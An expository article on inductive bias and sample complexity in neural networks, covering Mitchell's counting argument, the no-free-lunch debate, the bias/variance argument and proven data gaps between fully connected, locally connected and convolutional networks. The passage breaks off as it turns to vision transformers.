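# Inductive bias and background knowledge in neural networks: why learners without built-in structure need large datasets

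## What a learner assumes before it sees any data

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in the picture. The input passes through layers of simple units, and each link between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. The weights normally come from training, which starts with random values and adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs match the answers in a set of worked examples, the training data. The aim is generalisation, which means correct answers on inputs that were not in the training data.

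Many different rules fit any finite set of examples but disagree on other inputs, so a learner needs some basis besides the data for choosing among them. Its *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that make it favour one answer over others that fit the data equally well. The usage goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, apart from consistency with the training examples. Gordon and desJardins started from the same definition in their 1995 survey. Mitchell considered a learner that admits every possible rule and has no preference among them. On a new input, the rules that fit the training data split evenly between the possible answers, so the learner does no better than a lookup table of the cases it has already met.

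*Built-in structure* is an inductive bias that the designer puts into the network's wiring, while a *learned prior* is one that the network acquires from earlier training. Either may reflect *expert knowledge*, also called background knowledge, meaning the facts, rules or symmetries that people know about a task before any training. Other inductive biases are unintended side effects of the training procedure.

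### Counting the rules that fit

Simple arithmetic supports Mitchell's claim. Suppose the input is a string of 10 bits and the output is yes or no. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs, and a rule assigns yes or no to each, so there are 2^1024 rules, a number with 309 digits. If a teacher labels 1,000 of the inputs, nearly 98 percent of them, 2^24 = 16,777,216 rules still fit every label. At any one of the 24 unlabeled inputs, exactly half of these rules give yes and half give no, so the labels carry no information about the answer there. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove more generally that with n inputs, k possible outputs and m observed inputs, k^(n−m) functions fit the observations, and at every unobserved input they divide equally among the k outputs.

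If someone knows in advance that the answer depends on a single bit, there are only 20 candidate rules, two for each bit ("yes if the third bit is on", "yes if the third bit is off"). A few random examples usually rule out all but one.

Learning theory makes the contrast precise through *sample complexity*, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. Let H be a finite set of candidate rules that contains the true one, and let the learner return any member of H that fits all m of its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of that rule will be no more than ε provided that

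m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of candidates. To derive it, call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule gives the right answer on one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and on m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this no higher than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

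For 90 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence (ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), the bound is about 60 examples for the 20 single-bit rules. If all 2^1024 rules are possible, it rises to about 7,100, roughly seven times the number of inputs that exist. The bound is loose, since it gives a sufficient number of examples, not the minimum. A learner that memorised labels and guessed the rest at random would need to see about 820 of the 1,024 inputs to bring its expected error down to 10 percent. That is still four fifths of all inputs, and the number of inputs doubles with every additional bit.

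Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, the candidate set can be very large and still learnable. With 30 bits there are about 206 trillion rules of the form "yes if these bits are on and those bits are off". For 5 percent error with 99 percent confidence, the bound is only about 750 examples for these rules, compared with nearly 15 billion for all possible rules on 30 bits.

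Still, a small candidate set helps only if it is the right one. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, where arithmetic wraps round at 19. Suppose a learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fit these observations, but the first predicts 0 at 0 and the second predicts 9. The first belongs to a family of 361 straight lines and the second to a family of 361 cubics with fixed leading terms, and the bound is the same for both families. The three observations give no reason to prefer the first function, though most people would pick it without hesitation.

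### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, extended this kind of counting to all learning algorithms. He proved that they all have the same average error on inputs outside the training set when each answer is scored as right or wrong and every possible target function gets equal weight. For yes/no labels, that average is one half, the same as random guessing.

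Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and each time predicts, from the mornings before, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction method makes no errors in one of them, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Across all eight, a method that extrapolates the past therefore has the same record as one that predicts the opposite. Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing among methods by testing each on data held back from training. On average, choosing the method that does worst on the held-back data works just as well as choosing the one that does best.

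The theorem is limited because it averages over all conceivable worlds, and in nearly all of them the label of one input has no connection with the label of any other. As *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) puts it, "no real machine-learning problem lives in this world". Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks match it well.

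Wolpert does not dispute that the real world has structure. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies ever advocating the uniform average, and treats it as a tool for proving that performance depends on how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the problems it meets. The paper also argues that pointing to structure in the world does not establish which algorithm to use, since one must also say what the structure is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that whoever assumes the uniform average must first justify it. They keep a weaker result, which needs no average, that every algorithm working from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This seems the right conclusion to draw from the debate. It rules out a universal learner but leaves plenty of room for learners that suit the problems people actually have.

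Experiments have found evidence of this trade-off in current networks. A *transformer* is a network that can relate every part of its input to every other part, with few assumptions about how the input is laid out. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the fixed mathematical functions inside a small transformer with curves tuned to one task, froze the curves, and retrained the network from scratch. The tuned versions learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than the standard design, but many did worse than it when moved to a different toy task. On ordinary English and computer code the gains were small, though they carried over from one dataset to another. The toy tasks are very narrow, and the paper leaves open whether the loss of generality is inevitable.

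### The case for building structure in

In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) made a practical argument for putting knowledge into networks by hand. They split a learner's average squared error, beyond the noise in the data, into squared *bias* and *variance*. If the same learner is trained many times on different training sets of the same size, bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth, and variance measures how much its predictions change from one training set to the next. This statistical bias is a kind of error, whereas an inductive bias is an assumption. They are connected because a strong assumption reduces variance but, if it is false, increases statistical bias.

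A learner with few assumptions has low bias and high variance, and the remedy for high variance is more data. One paper argued that for a problem such as reading any handwritten character in any style, size and lighting, a sufficiently large training set "exists only in theory". The alternative was "to prewire the important generalizations".

They supported this with an experiment on handwritten numerals, stored as 16×16 black-and-white images. One method, nearest neighbours, labels a new image by finding the most similar training images. When similarity was measured by the number of differing pixels, the method's best performance almost equalled that of a trained neural network. They then replaced this measure with one based on how far an image must bend or stretch to match another, ignoring sideways shifts. The error fell significantly. The training examples and the lookup rule were unchanged,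 so the gain came from the knowledge that shifting a numeral sideways doesn't change which numeral it is.

Geman and colleagues thought a general-purpose network was adequate for some tasks, such as judging loan applications, where a lender might have many thousands of past records and only 20 or so variables. They were worried about perception, for which they concluded that "important properties must be built-in", perhaps with some tuning by experience afterwards.

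The trade-off between assumptions and data is a mathematical result and still holds. The claim that gathering enough data was impossible has held up less well, because it was a judgement about the datasets and computers of 1992. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that in image recognition, even networks with modest built-in structure have since largely been replaced by methods with less.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) consider a common type of network whose output, plotted against the input, consists of straight pieces joined at corners. They trained one with twelve hidden units to reproduce the curve x². As they increased the training set from 5 points to 150, the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data served mostly to put the corners in the right places. With more input variables, the network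 also needs many more pieces. If the target is assumed only to be smooth, an error of ε over d variables takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is a hundred pieces for two variables and ten billion for ten. A photograph has thousands of variables, so learning from photographs must exploit some regularity beyond smoothness.

### Three ways to wire a layer

The most familiar built-in structure is the kind found in image networks. Consider a small colour image of 32×32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Let the next layer be a single 32×32 map of 1,024 units, one for each position, which might for instance come to mark where the image contains a vertical edge. There are three standard ways to connect the two, and they differ greatly in how many weights training has to set. (The counts assume windows of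 3×3 pixels, padding at the borders, and no constant terms.)

| Layer | What each unit receives | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All 3,072 input numbers, with its own weight for each | 3,072 × 1,024 = 3,145,728 |
| Locally connected | The 27 numbers in a 3×3 window, with its own weight for each | 27 × 1,024 = 27,648 |
| Convolutional | The 27 numbers in a 3×3 window, with the same 27 weights at every position | 27 |

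A *fully connected network* uses the first kind of layer throughout. The second row adds *locality*, the restriction that each unit sees only a small neighbourhood of the input, which cuts the count by a factor of about 114. The third adds *weight sharing*, the use of the same weights at every position, which cuts it by a further factor of 1,024. A *convolution* combines the two by applying one small filter at every position of the input. Locality encodes the knowledge that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to belong together, and weight sharing encodes the knowledge that an edge on the left of the picture looks like an edge on the right. A fully connected layer could in principle arrive at the same solution by setting most of its weights to zero and making the rest repeat, but it would have to learn to do so from examples.

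Image networks usually use *pooling*, which merges the outputs of several units into one. *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (Cohen and Shashua, 2016) analyses a relative of the convolutional network that is easier to study mathematically. It proves that the shape of the pooling windows determines which parts of an image a network of moderate size can relate to each other in complicated ways. The usual square windows favour relations between nearby pixels, while windows that join each point with its mirror image favour relations between the two halves of a symmetrical picture. A designer who knows that the data are symmetrical can therefore choose mirrored windows.

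### Why the number of weights does not settle the matter

The finite-class bound increases with the number of weights, but this does not establish that a fully connected network needs more data because it has more weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, a layer with 27 weights can express at most 2^864 different functions, and the bound (again at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05) is about 6,000 examples. For the layer with 3,145,728 weights, it is nearly 700 million.

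This does not hold in practice. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, has only 60,000 images, yet networks with far more weights than that learn it well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe the general puzzle in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Modern networks often fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well, although in classical statistics a perfect fit is a warning of poor generalisation. The classical bounds remain true for such networks but are too weak to guarantee anything.

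The gap arises because a weight count measures only one sort of inductive bias. A *restriction* bias limits which functions the learner can express, and a *preference* bias ranks the functions within that limit. Two networks that can represent exactly the same functions may still learn different ones, because training steers them towards different parts of the set. A popular explanation for why large networks generalise is that training steers them towards simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of the way this explanation borrows from the older theory. That theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a whole *class* of functions to good generalisation, but no comparable theorem covers the simplicity of the individual function that training selects. It is therefore still an assumption that simple functions in this sense are the ones that generalise. It does seem clear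 that a network's wiring has to be judged together with its training method, and for one image-like task there is a proof that the two together determine how many examples the network needs.

### Where expert knowledge enters

A person who knows something about a task can build that knowledge into a network's inputs, wiring, starting weights, training objective or training data. Suppose a botanist is helping to train a network to tell from a photograph whether a leaf is diseased.

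The botanist might begin with the inputs and give the learner the share of the leaf that has turned brown instead of raw pixels. Geman and colleagues made a similar change in their numeral experiment when they used a new distance measure, which changed how the learner compared its inputs.

Built-in structure is knowledge in a network's wiring, and convolution is one example. Convolution also illustrates *equivariance*, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. If a brown spot moves five pixels to the right in the photograph, its mark in the convolutional map also moves five pixels to the right. The final verdict, "diseased", should not change, a property called *invariance*. Ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotations, so a designer who wants that property must build it in separately. Rocha and colleagues point out that such designs work only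 where the designer has supplied the correct structure.

The starting weights can come from the botanist's written rule, translated into numbers, or from *pretraining*, which means training on a large general dataset before training on the task of interest. For example, a network might learn to name everyday objects from a million photographs and then train on 500 photographs of leaves. The first stage gives the network a learned prior about edges, textures and shapes, so it can learn the second task from fewer examples. The counting argument also applies to pretraining. Ebtekar and colleagues apply it to whole tasks instead of single inputs, and find that past tasks give no information about the next one unless one assumes that the tasks resemble each other. This assumption is often reasonable, but it has to come from a source other than the data.

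The botanist's knowledge might be added to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as a penalty for classifying a photograph and its mirror image differently. A more direct method is *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of training examples so that the network learns which differences to ignore. In this case, the training data would include a mirrored copy of each leaf with the same label. Augmentation is easy to apply and works with any wiring, but the network learns the symmetry only approximately, whereas an equivariant layer has it exactly from the start. Both methods can do harm when the assumed symmetry is false. For example, turning images upside down is harmless for leaves but changes a handwritten 6 into a 9.

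How much data built-in structure saves depends on the size of the dataset. On a plot of a network's error against the number of training examples, with both axes logarithmic, the points often lie close to a straight line, whose slope is called the *scaling exponent*. (The same plot works with computing power on the horizontal axis.) An exponent of about −0.3 means that ten times as much data halves the error. Built-in structure may lower the line without changing its slope, which reduces the data needed by the same factor at every size. It may also make the line steeper, so that the saving grows with the dataset. If the structure relies on a slightly wrong assumption, the line eventually flattens at an error that more data cannot remove, and a network without that assumption can overtake it.

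## A task where fully connected networks provably need far more examples

A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, note that the standard methods of learning theory therefore could not prove that convolutional networks need fewer examples. Those methods depend only on which functions a network can represent, not on how training picks one, and by that measure the fully connected network is never worse. The number of weights does not explain the difference either. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, trained both kinds of network at several depths and widths on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the convolutional ones were more accurate regardless of size.

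So the difference must come from training, which is hard to analyse because the weights of a deep network change in complicated ways. Li and colleagues avoided this difficulty by finding a symmetry that ordinary training preserves at every step.

### Rotating the data changes nothing

An input of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A rotation of that space moves points but keeps all lengths and angles the same (mirror reflections count as rotations here). In two dimensions, a 45-degree rotation replaces the pair (x₁, x₂) with ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2). Turning a photograph on its side is one special case, but a typical rotation replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of all the pixels. The result looks like static, although the opposite rotation would restore the picture.

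Suppose two people train the same fully connected network on the same labelled examples, but the second person has first applied one fixed rotation U to every input. Take the simplest network, a single unit with a list of weights w whose prediction for an input x is w·x. If the columns of X are the training inputs, y holds the labels and η is the step size, gradient descent on the squared error repeats the update

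w ← w − ηX(Xᵀw − y).

The second person has UX in place of X. If their weights are Uw at a step where the first person's are w, their predictions on the training examples are (UX)ᵀ(Uw) = Xᵀw, the same as the first person's, because UᵀU is the identity. The update then gives Uw − ηUX(Xᵀw − y), which is U times the first person's new weights. The second person's weights therefore remain a rotated copy of the first person's throughout training. The two people's predictions on a new input also agree, since (Uw)·(Ux) = w·x.

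This requires the second person's starting weights to be a rotated copy of the first person's, which people don't arrange in practice. But if each person draws every starting weight independently from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, the list Uw is exactly as likely as the list w, so the two people get the same results on average over random starts. The argument extends to networks of any depth and width because only the first layer receives the input directly. Each unit in that layer behaves like the single unit above, and the later layers receive the same numbers in both cases. Li and colleagues show that momentum, changes of step size during training and a penalty on the squared size of the weights all preserve the symmetry.

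A fully connected network trained in this way therefore learns, on average, exactly as well from the static as from the photographs. Its training does not use the fact that some pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network does not have this symmetry, because after the rotation each value in a 3×3 window is a mixture of pixels from the whole picture. Researchers have since used this idea to test learners on tabular data, by rotating the columns and checking which learners get worse.

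Because of the symmetry, the network can also use only the inner products between the new input and the training inputs to make a prediction, as the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* explain (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023). (The inner product of two lists is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.) If all those inner products are zero, the training data don't help with the new input.

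### A small task with 1,000 coordinates

Li and colleagues begin with a task simple enough to work by hand. Each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. With d = 1,000 there are 2,000 possible inputs, all equally likely.

After training on 500 random examples, the network has been given non-zero numbers on at most 500 of the 1,000 coordinates. At least half the time, then, a new input has its non-zero number on a coordinate that was zero in every training example. If this is coordinate 700, the reflection that changes its sign leaves all the training examples unchanged. By the symmetry, the network is therefore just as likely to answer "plus" when coordinate 700 holds +1 as when it holds −1. Those two inputs have opposite labels, so the network is wrong half the time on average on these inputs, and its overall error is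 at least 25 percent.

Repeats make the true figure a little worse. After m random examples, the chance that a given coordinate is still unseen is 0.999^m, and the average error is at least half of that. For m = 500, this lower bound is about 30 percent. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes at least 1,600 examples, and reducing it to 1 percent takes about 3,900, nearly twice the number of inputs that exist.

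In the single linear unit, each training step changes the weight on coordinate 700 in proportion to the input's value at that coordinate. That value is zero in every training example, so the weight keeps its random starting value, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The unit could represent the correct rule by giving every coordinate the same positive weight, but it has to learn each weight separately.

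A convolutional network with a filter one number wide applies the same weight w at every position and adds up the results, so its output is w times the non-zero number. Training on an example with +1 and the label "plus", or with −1 and the label "minus", increases w. Once w is positive, the network classifies all 2,000 inputs correctly, and a single example is enough to make it positive.

### Why the gap grows to d²

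In this small task the fully connected network needs a number of examples proportional to d. The main theorem of Li and colleagues proves a stronger lower bound on a task that is hardly more complicated. Each input consists of 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label records whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second half. To get below some fixed error rate, any learner with the rotation symmetry needs on the order of d² examples. A two-layer convolutional network needs a number that depends on the desired error and confidence but does not grow with d.

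The convolutional network needs fewer examples because a filter one number wide can square each entry, and pooling can then add up the squares in each half. Training only has to find two output weights and a constant. Part of this advantage comes from the pooling, since the blocks it sums over must line up with the two halves.

The task is much harder for a fully connected network. If a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, then a² − b² = 2uv. A rotation therefore turns the question "which half has more energy?" into "is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ positive?", where u and v are the two halves of the rotated input. Rotating v alone, by any rotation U of d-dimensional space, gives another question of the same type, "is u·(Uv) positive?". Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so without their labels they don't show which of these questions is the right one. A learner with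 the rotation symmetry has to be able to learn them all.

A rotation of d-dimensional space has d(d−1)/2 free angles, one for each pair of axes, or 499,500 when d = 1,000. Li and colleagues prove that the number of clearly different questions these rotations produce grows exponentially with the number of angles. A yes/no label carries at most one bit of information, so singling out the right question takes on the order of d² labels.

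The theorem does not specify its constants, but a companion result on a related task gives explicit numbers. The input is d Gaussian numbers, and the learner sees the exact value of α₁x₁² + … + α_d x_d², with the coefficients unknown. A convolutional network with one output weight for each square needs at most d examples. Rotating the input introduces cross terms such as x₁x₂, and a general expression with both squares and cross terms has d(d+1)/2 coefficients. A learner with the rotation symmetry needs at least (1 − ε)d(d+3)/2 − 1 examples to reduce the squared error to a fraction ε of the error from always predicting zero. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 451,000 examples, compared with at most 1,000 for the convolutional network.

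In 2004, Andrew Ng used rotation symmetry to prove a gap of order d between two simpler kinds of learner. But for deep networks, his method would show only that each training recipe does badly on some task, and a recipe with a different step size or penalty might still succeed on that task. Li and colleagues showed that every recipe with rotation symmetry does badly on the same task.

They also tested the prediction on inputs the size of a small colour image (3×32×32 numbers), labelled by whether the first colour channel had more energy than the second. The convolutional networks had 10 channels in each hidden layer, while the fully connected ones had thousands of hidden units. The convolutional networks did better at every training-set size, both on Gaussian noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs. The photographs are not rotation-symmetric, so the theorem does not cover the CIFAR-10 test.

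Many networks today train with Adam, a version of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. Because Adam treats each coordinate individually, rotating the data changes the outcome, but shuffling the coordinates does not, as long as every input is shuffled the same way. For learners with this weaker symmetry, Li and colleagues prove a weaker bound. In their task, each input is a row of d pixels, all black except for two white ones, and the label records whether the white pixels are next to each other or have one black pixel between them. A fully connected network trained with Adam needs at least d/10 examples to bring its error down to 25 percent. A suitable convolutional network makes no errors, with probability 1 − δ, after log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples. For 1,000 pixels, the fully connected network needs at least 100 examples,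 while 9 are enough for the convolutional network to make no errors with 99 percent probability.

### Locality and weight sharing

A convolutional network has both locality and weight sharing, so results on the energy task don't show how much each contributes. Their contributions can be separated by adding a locally connected network, which has only locality, to the comparison. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, compared fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks on one task.

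Each input has 4d Gaussian numbers, grouped into 2d neighbouring pairs. The target output is the product of two totals, one for each half of the input, with a scaling factor and a cap on large values. Each total is the sum, over the pairs in its half, of the square of the first number minus the square of the second. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent from a Gaussian initialization needs on the order of d² examples, a locally connected one about d, and a convolutional one no more than about (log d)², ignoring smaller factors.

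Wang and Wu trace each bound to the symmetries of training, meaning the changes to the input that make no difference to how the network learns. A fully connected network learns the same way however the input is rotated, so the examples must settle on the order of d² angles. A locally connected network already has the right pairs, but its random starting weights treat the two numbers in a pair alike, so it must learn from examples which one counts positively. Because its weights are separate for each of the 2d pairs, it must learn this for every pair, which means 2,000 yes/no facts when d = 1,000. A convolutional network applies the same filter to every pair, so it needs to learn the fact only once.

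The upper bounds are weaker evidence than the lower ones. They apply to the best fit under a penalty on large weights, and Wang and Wu do not prove that gradient descent finds that fit. In a related experiment with 4,096 inputs, 400 examples and no penalty, they found that a six-layer convolutional network trained with Adam could learn rules that depend on only a few inputs, even when those inputs were far apart. A small fully connected network and ordinary linear regression fitted the training data but failed on new inputs.

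Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) argue in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* that neither of these tasks resembles vision. In a photograph of a cat, a local pattern determines the label, the rest is background, and the cat may be anywhere. In the two earlier tasks, every input number affects the label, and the proofs of the d² bound rely on interactions between the two halves of the input. Lahoti and colleagues therefore divide each input into k patches of d numbers. They multiply a hidden pattern by +1 or −1, place it in one randomly chosen patch, and add Gaussian noise to all the patches. The label is the sign of the multiplier.

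On this task a fully connected network needs on the order of k²d examples. Lahoti and colleagues attribute one factor of k to finding where the patches are and the other to learning the pattern separately in each patch. A locally connected network avoids the first factor, and a convolutional network avoids both. They derived their upper bounds by analyzing a procedure similar to gradient descent, so the comparison holds for training that can be run in practice.

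| Task | Numbers per input | Fully connected | Locally connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which half has more energy (Li and colleagues) | 2d | at least d² | not analysed | constant |
| Product of two sums over pairs (Wang and Wu) | 4d | at least d² | about d | at most (log d)² |
| Pattern hidden in one of k patches (Lahoti and colleagues) | kd | at least k²d | between kd and k(k + d) | at most k + d |

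The entries are orders of magnitude, without constants, noise levels or slowly growing factors. With 100 patches of 1,000 numbers each, the last row comes to 10 million for the fully connected network, 100,000 to 110,000 for the locally connected one, and at most 1,100 for the convolutional one.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied a task in which weight sharing gives no benefit and locality is decisive. The input is a string of n bits, and the label depends only on k consecutive bits at an unknown position, where k is about log n. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the ten bits could be in 991 positions. But a fully connected network whose initial weights treat all coordinates alike gains nothing from the bits being consecutive, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten bits out of 1,000.

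Training therefore starts where the loss is almost flat. When the label is the product of the ten bits (written as +1 and −1), the bound of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz implies that the gradient at the first training step has an average squared length below 10⁻¹², even for a network with a million hidden units. Their analysis uses the exact average over all possible inputs, so the obstacle is computational and extra data would not help.

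Cagnetta and colleagues explain why the task is easy for the network with windows. Ten bits can form 1,024 patterns, and each random filter responds to only one. By the coupon-collector calculation, it takes about 7,100 random filters on average to include one for every pattern, and the last layer then only has to give each the right weight. The filters need not be the same at every position, so locally connected networks do as well as convolutional ones.

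### How much a symmetry can save

Weight sharing is the simplest way to build a symmetry into a network, and mathematicians have worked out how many examples a known symmetry is worth in general. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, give the answer for kernel regression, a method that predicts a new value by combining the training examples according to a fixed measure of similarity. Suppose the right answer stays the same under every transformation in some set G, such as the eight rotations and reflections of a square. (Mathematicians call such a set a group.) With n examples and noise of variance σ², the best achievable error is proportional to

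(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where s measures how smooth the target function is, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space after merging all inputs that the symmetry treats as equal.

If G is finite, merging divides the volume by the number of transformations and leaves the dimension unchanged. This is equivalent to multiplying n by the size of G, so 500 photographs with the eightfold symmetry of a square are worth up to 4,000 without it, but the scaling exponent stays the same. A continuous symmetry, such as rotation by any angle, also lowers the dimension, so the error falls faster as the data grow. For example, with s = 4, reducing the dimension from 6 to 3 changes the exponent from −0.57 to −0.73, so ten times as much data divides the error by 5.3 instead of 3.7.

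Imposing the symmetry gains at most a factor of the size of G. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) that the gain approaches this limit only as the number of examples grows. With few examples, a learner can fit only simple functions, and many of these, such as constant functions, already respect the symmetry, so imposing it rules out little.

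Kernel regression uses a fixed measure of similarity, whereas a neural network learns its own features. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, obtain an exact result for networks that learn features. A small convolutional network with fixed weights, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, is trained to reproduce the labels, using each example once. The input has P positions with D features at each. If the positions are statistically independent, a convolutional student follows exactly the same learning curve as a locally connected one, but P times faster. This is because each example gives the shared filter P corrections, one from each position, but gives each of the locally connected student's separate filters only one.

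The saving from locality is much smaller in their setting. A student whose filter is as wide as the teacher's needs a number of examples proportional to D, and one with a wider filter needs D log D. Several shifted copies of the right filter fit equally well inside the wider one, and training stalls until small random differences in the initial weights favour one of them. Even the wide-filter student has weight sharing and the layout of the positions built in, so it has far less to learn than the fully connected networks of Wang and Wu.

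Nearby positions in natural images are strongly correlated, which affects whether sharing a filter helps. When the labels are noisy, the errors of a shared filter tend to point the same way at every position and add up, while those of separate filters partly cancel. For six positions with correlation 0.5 and the same small step size, Mori and Weber's formula gives the convolutional student a final error about 3.2 times that of the locally connected one. If each student instead uses its best step size, the locally connected student has the lower error after short training runs and the convolutional student after long ones. In their model, every pair of positions has the same correlation, but in photographs correlation fades with distance, so the training length at which the ranking switches for real images is unknown.

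### Small windows and the step size

These results concern tasks whose rule suits a convolution. In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) make no assumption about the rule and study why gradient descent tends to find solutions that generalise when the network is large enough to memorise its training set.

Their explanation starts with the step size. If a training objective depends on a single weight w as ½λw², where λ is the curvature, a gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. When λ is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and training cannot settle. In a network with many weights, the same limit applies to the largest curvature in any direction, so gradient descent with large steps can settle only at fairly flat solutions.

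Flatness prevents memorisation only if memorising requires curvature, and it may not in a fully connected network trained on inputs spread over a high-dimensional sphere. A hidden unit in such a network can respond to only one training example, and a unit that is so rarely active adds very little curvature. With enough of these units, the network can memorise the whole training set. A unit with a small window, however, processes patches from all over every training image. Small patches resemble each other, so a unit that responds to one usually responds to many, and using it to memorise a single image disturbs the predictions for the rest.

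Liang and colleagues prove this for networks with two layers. On data from a high-dimensional sphere, the gap between training error and true error shrinks with the number of examples at a rate that approaches n^(−1/6) when the patches are small. At that rate, ten times as much data reduces the gap by only about a third. The gap shrank faster in their simulations. With 400 inputs, ten times the data cut it about sevenfold, while the gap for a fully connected network with only 10 inputs shrank by about 7 percent. They also extended the proof to networks with separate weights at each position, so the result doesn't depend on weight sharing.

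The protection disappears when the patches are too distinctive. If each training example contains a patch that one unit can separate from all the others, a network can fit arbitrary labels and still be flat enough for training to settle there. Liang and colleagues produced this failure with random patches. Photographs seem to avoid it. In ten million 3×3 colour patches from CIFAR-10, each a list of 27 numbers, three directions account for 90 percent of the variation, while whole images need more than 100. When Liang and colleagues added noise to the labels, a two-layer convolutional network stopped improving on the training set at roughly the noise level, while a fully connected network of the same width fit the noise. Both networks were trained with the same step size and reached the curvature limit.

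Deep networks are harder to analyse because each layer receives patches of the previous layer's output, which changes during training. Liang and colleagues leave that case open.

### How far the proofs reach

The tasks in the lower bounds are artificial. Most use Gaussian inputs, which have no objects, edges or textures, and comparing the energy of two halves of a list does not require a neural network. The hidden-pattern task of Lahoti and colleagues is closer to vision, but their networks have a single hidden layer and a special function for filtering out noise. A lower bound on a chosen task proves that the gap can be large, but not how large it is for classifying images of cats and dogs.

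The lower bound also benefits from assuming Gaussian inputs, which have the same distribution in every direction. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, and a learner might pick up useful structure from that alone. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the rotation argument to classification tasks in which the probability of each label depends on only a few of the inputs. In its experiments the gap persisted when the inputs varied more in some directions than in others, but this has not been proved. There is also evidence that fully connected networks can recover some of the missing structure. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), cited by Mori and Weber, showed that localised filters can emerge in a fully connected network when the inputs have suitable non-Gaussian statistics. This is consistent with the rotation argument,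 which limits how quickly such a network learns but not what it can eventually learn.

Pretraining violates an assumption of the proof, which requires the distribution of the first layer's starting weights to stay the same under any rotation. Li and colleagues list starting weights without this property among the exceptions. In the task with 1,000 coordinates, if the network has first learned from other data to tell whether the sum of 1,000 numbers is positive, its weights are all positive and roughly equal. It then gets the sign task right on every coordinate before seeing any examples of that task. Rotating the new task's inputs but not the earlier data would remove this advantage.

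The network had to learn 1,000 weights from the earlier data, however, and the rotation argument applies to that first stage because it began from random weights. The argument also applies to the two stages together, since rotating both datasets in the same way would not change the result. Pretraining can therefore let a fully connected network learn a task from few examples only if the earlier data already contain the information that a convolution has built into its wiring.

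## Image recognition: convolutional networks and vision transformers as datasets grow

Researchers have compared convolution with less structured designs most thoroughly on photographs, using datasets that range from a few thousand images to four billion. For almost a decade after 2012, convolutional networks had the best results on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2020, researchers at Google replaced the convolutions with a transformer, a design that came from language processing. The transformer did worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but better after pretraining on 300 million images. Later experiments only partly support the conclusion many people in the field drew, that enough data makes built-in structure unnecessary.

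### From pixels to patches

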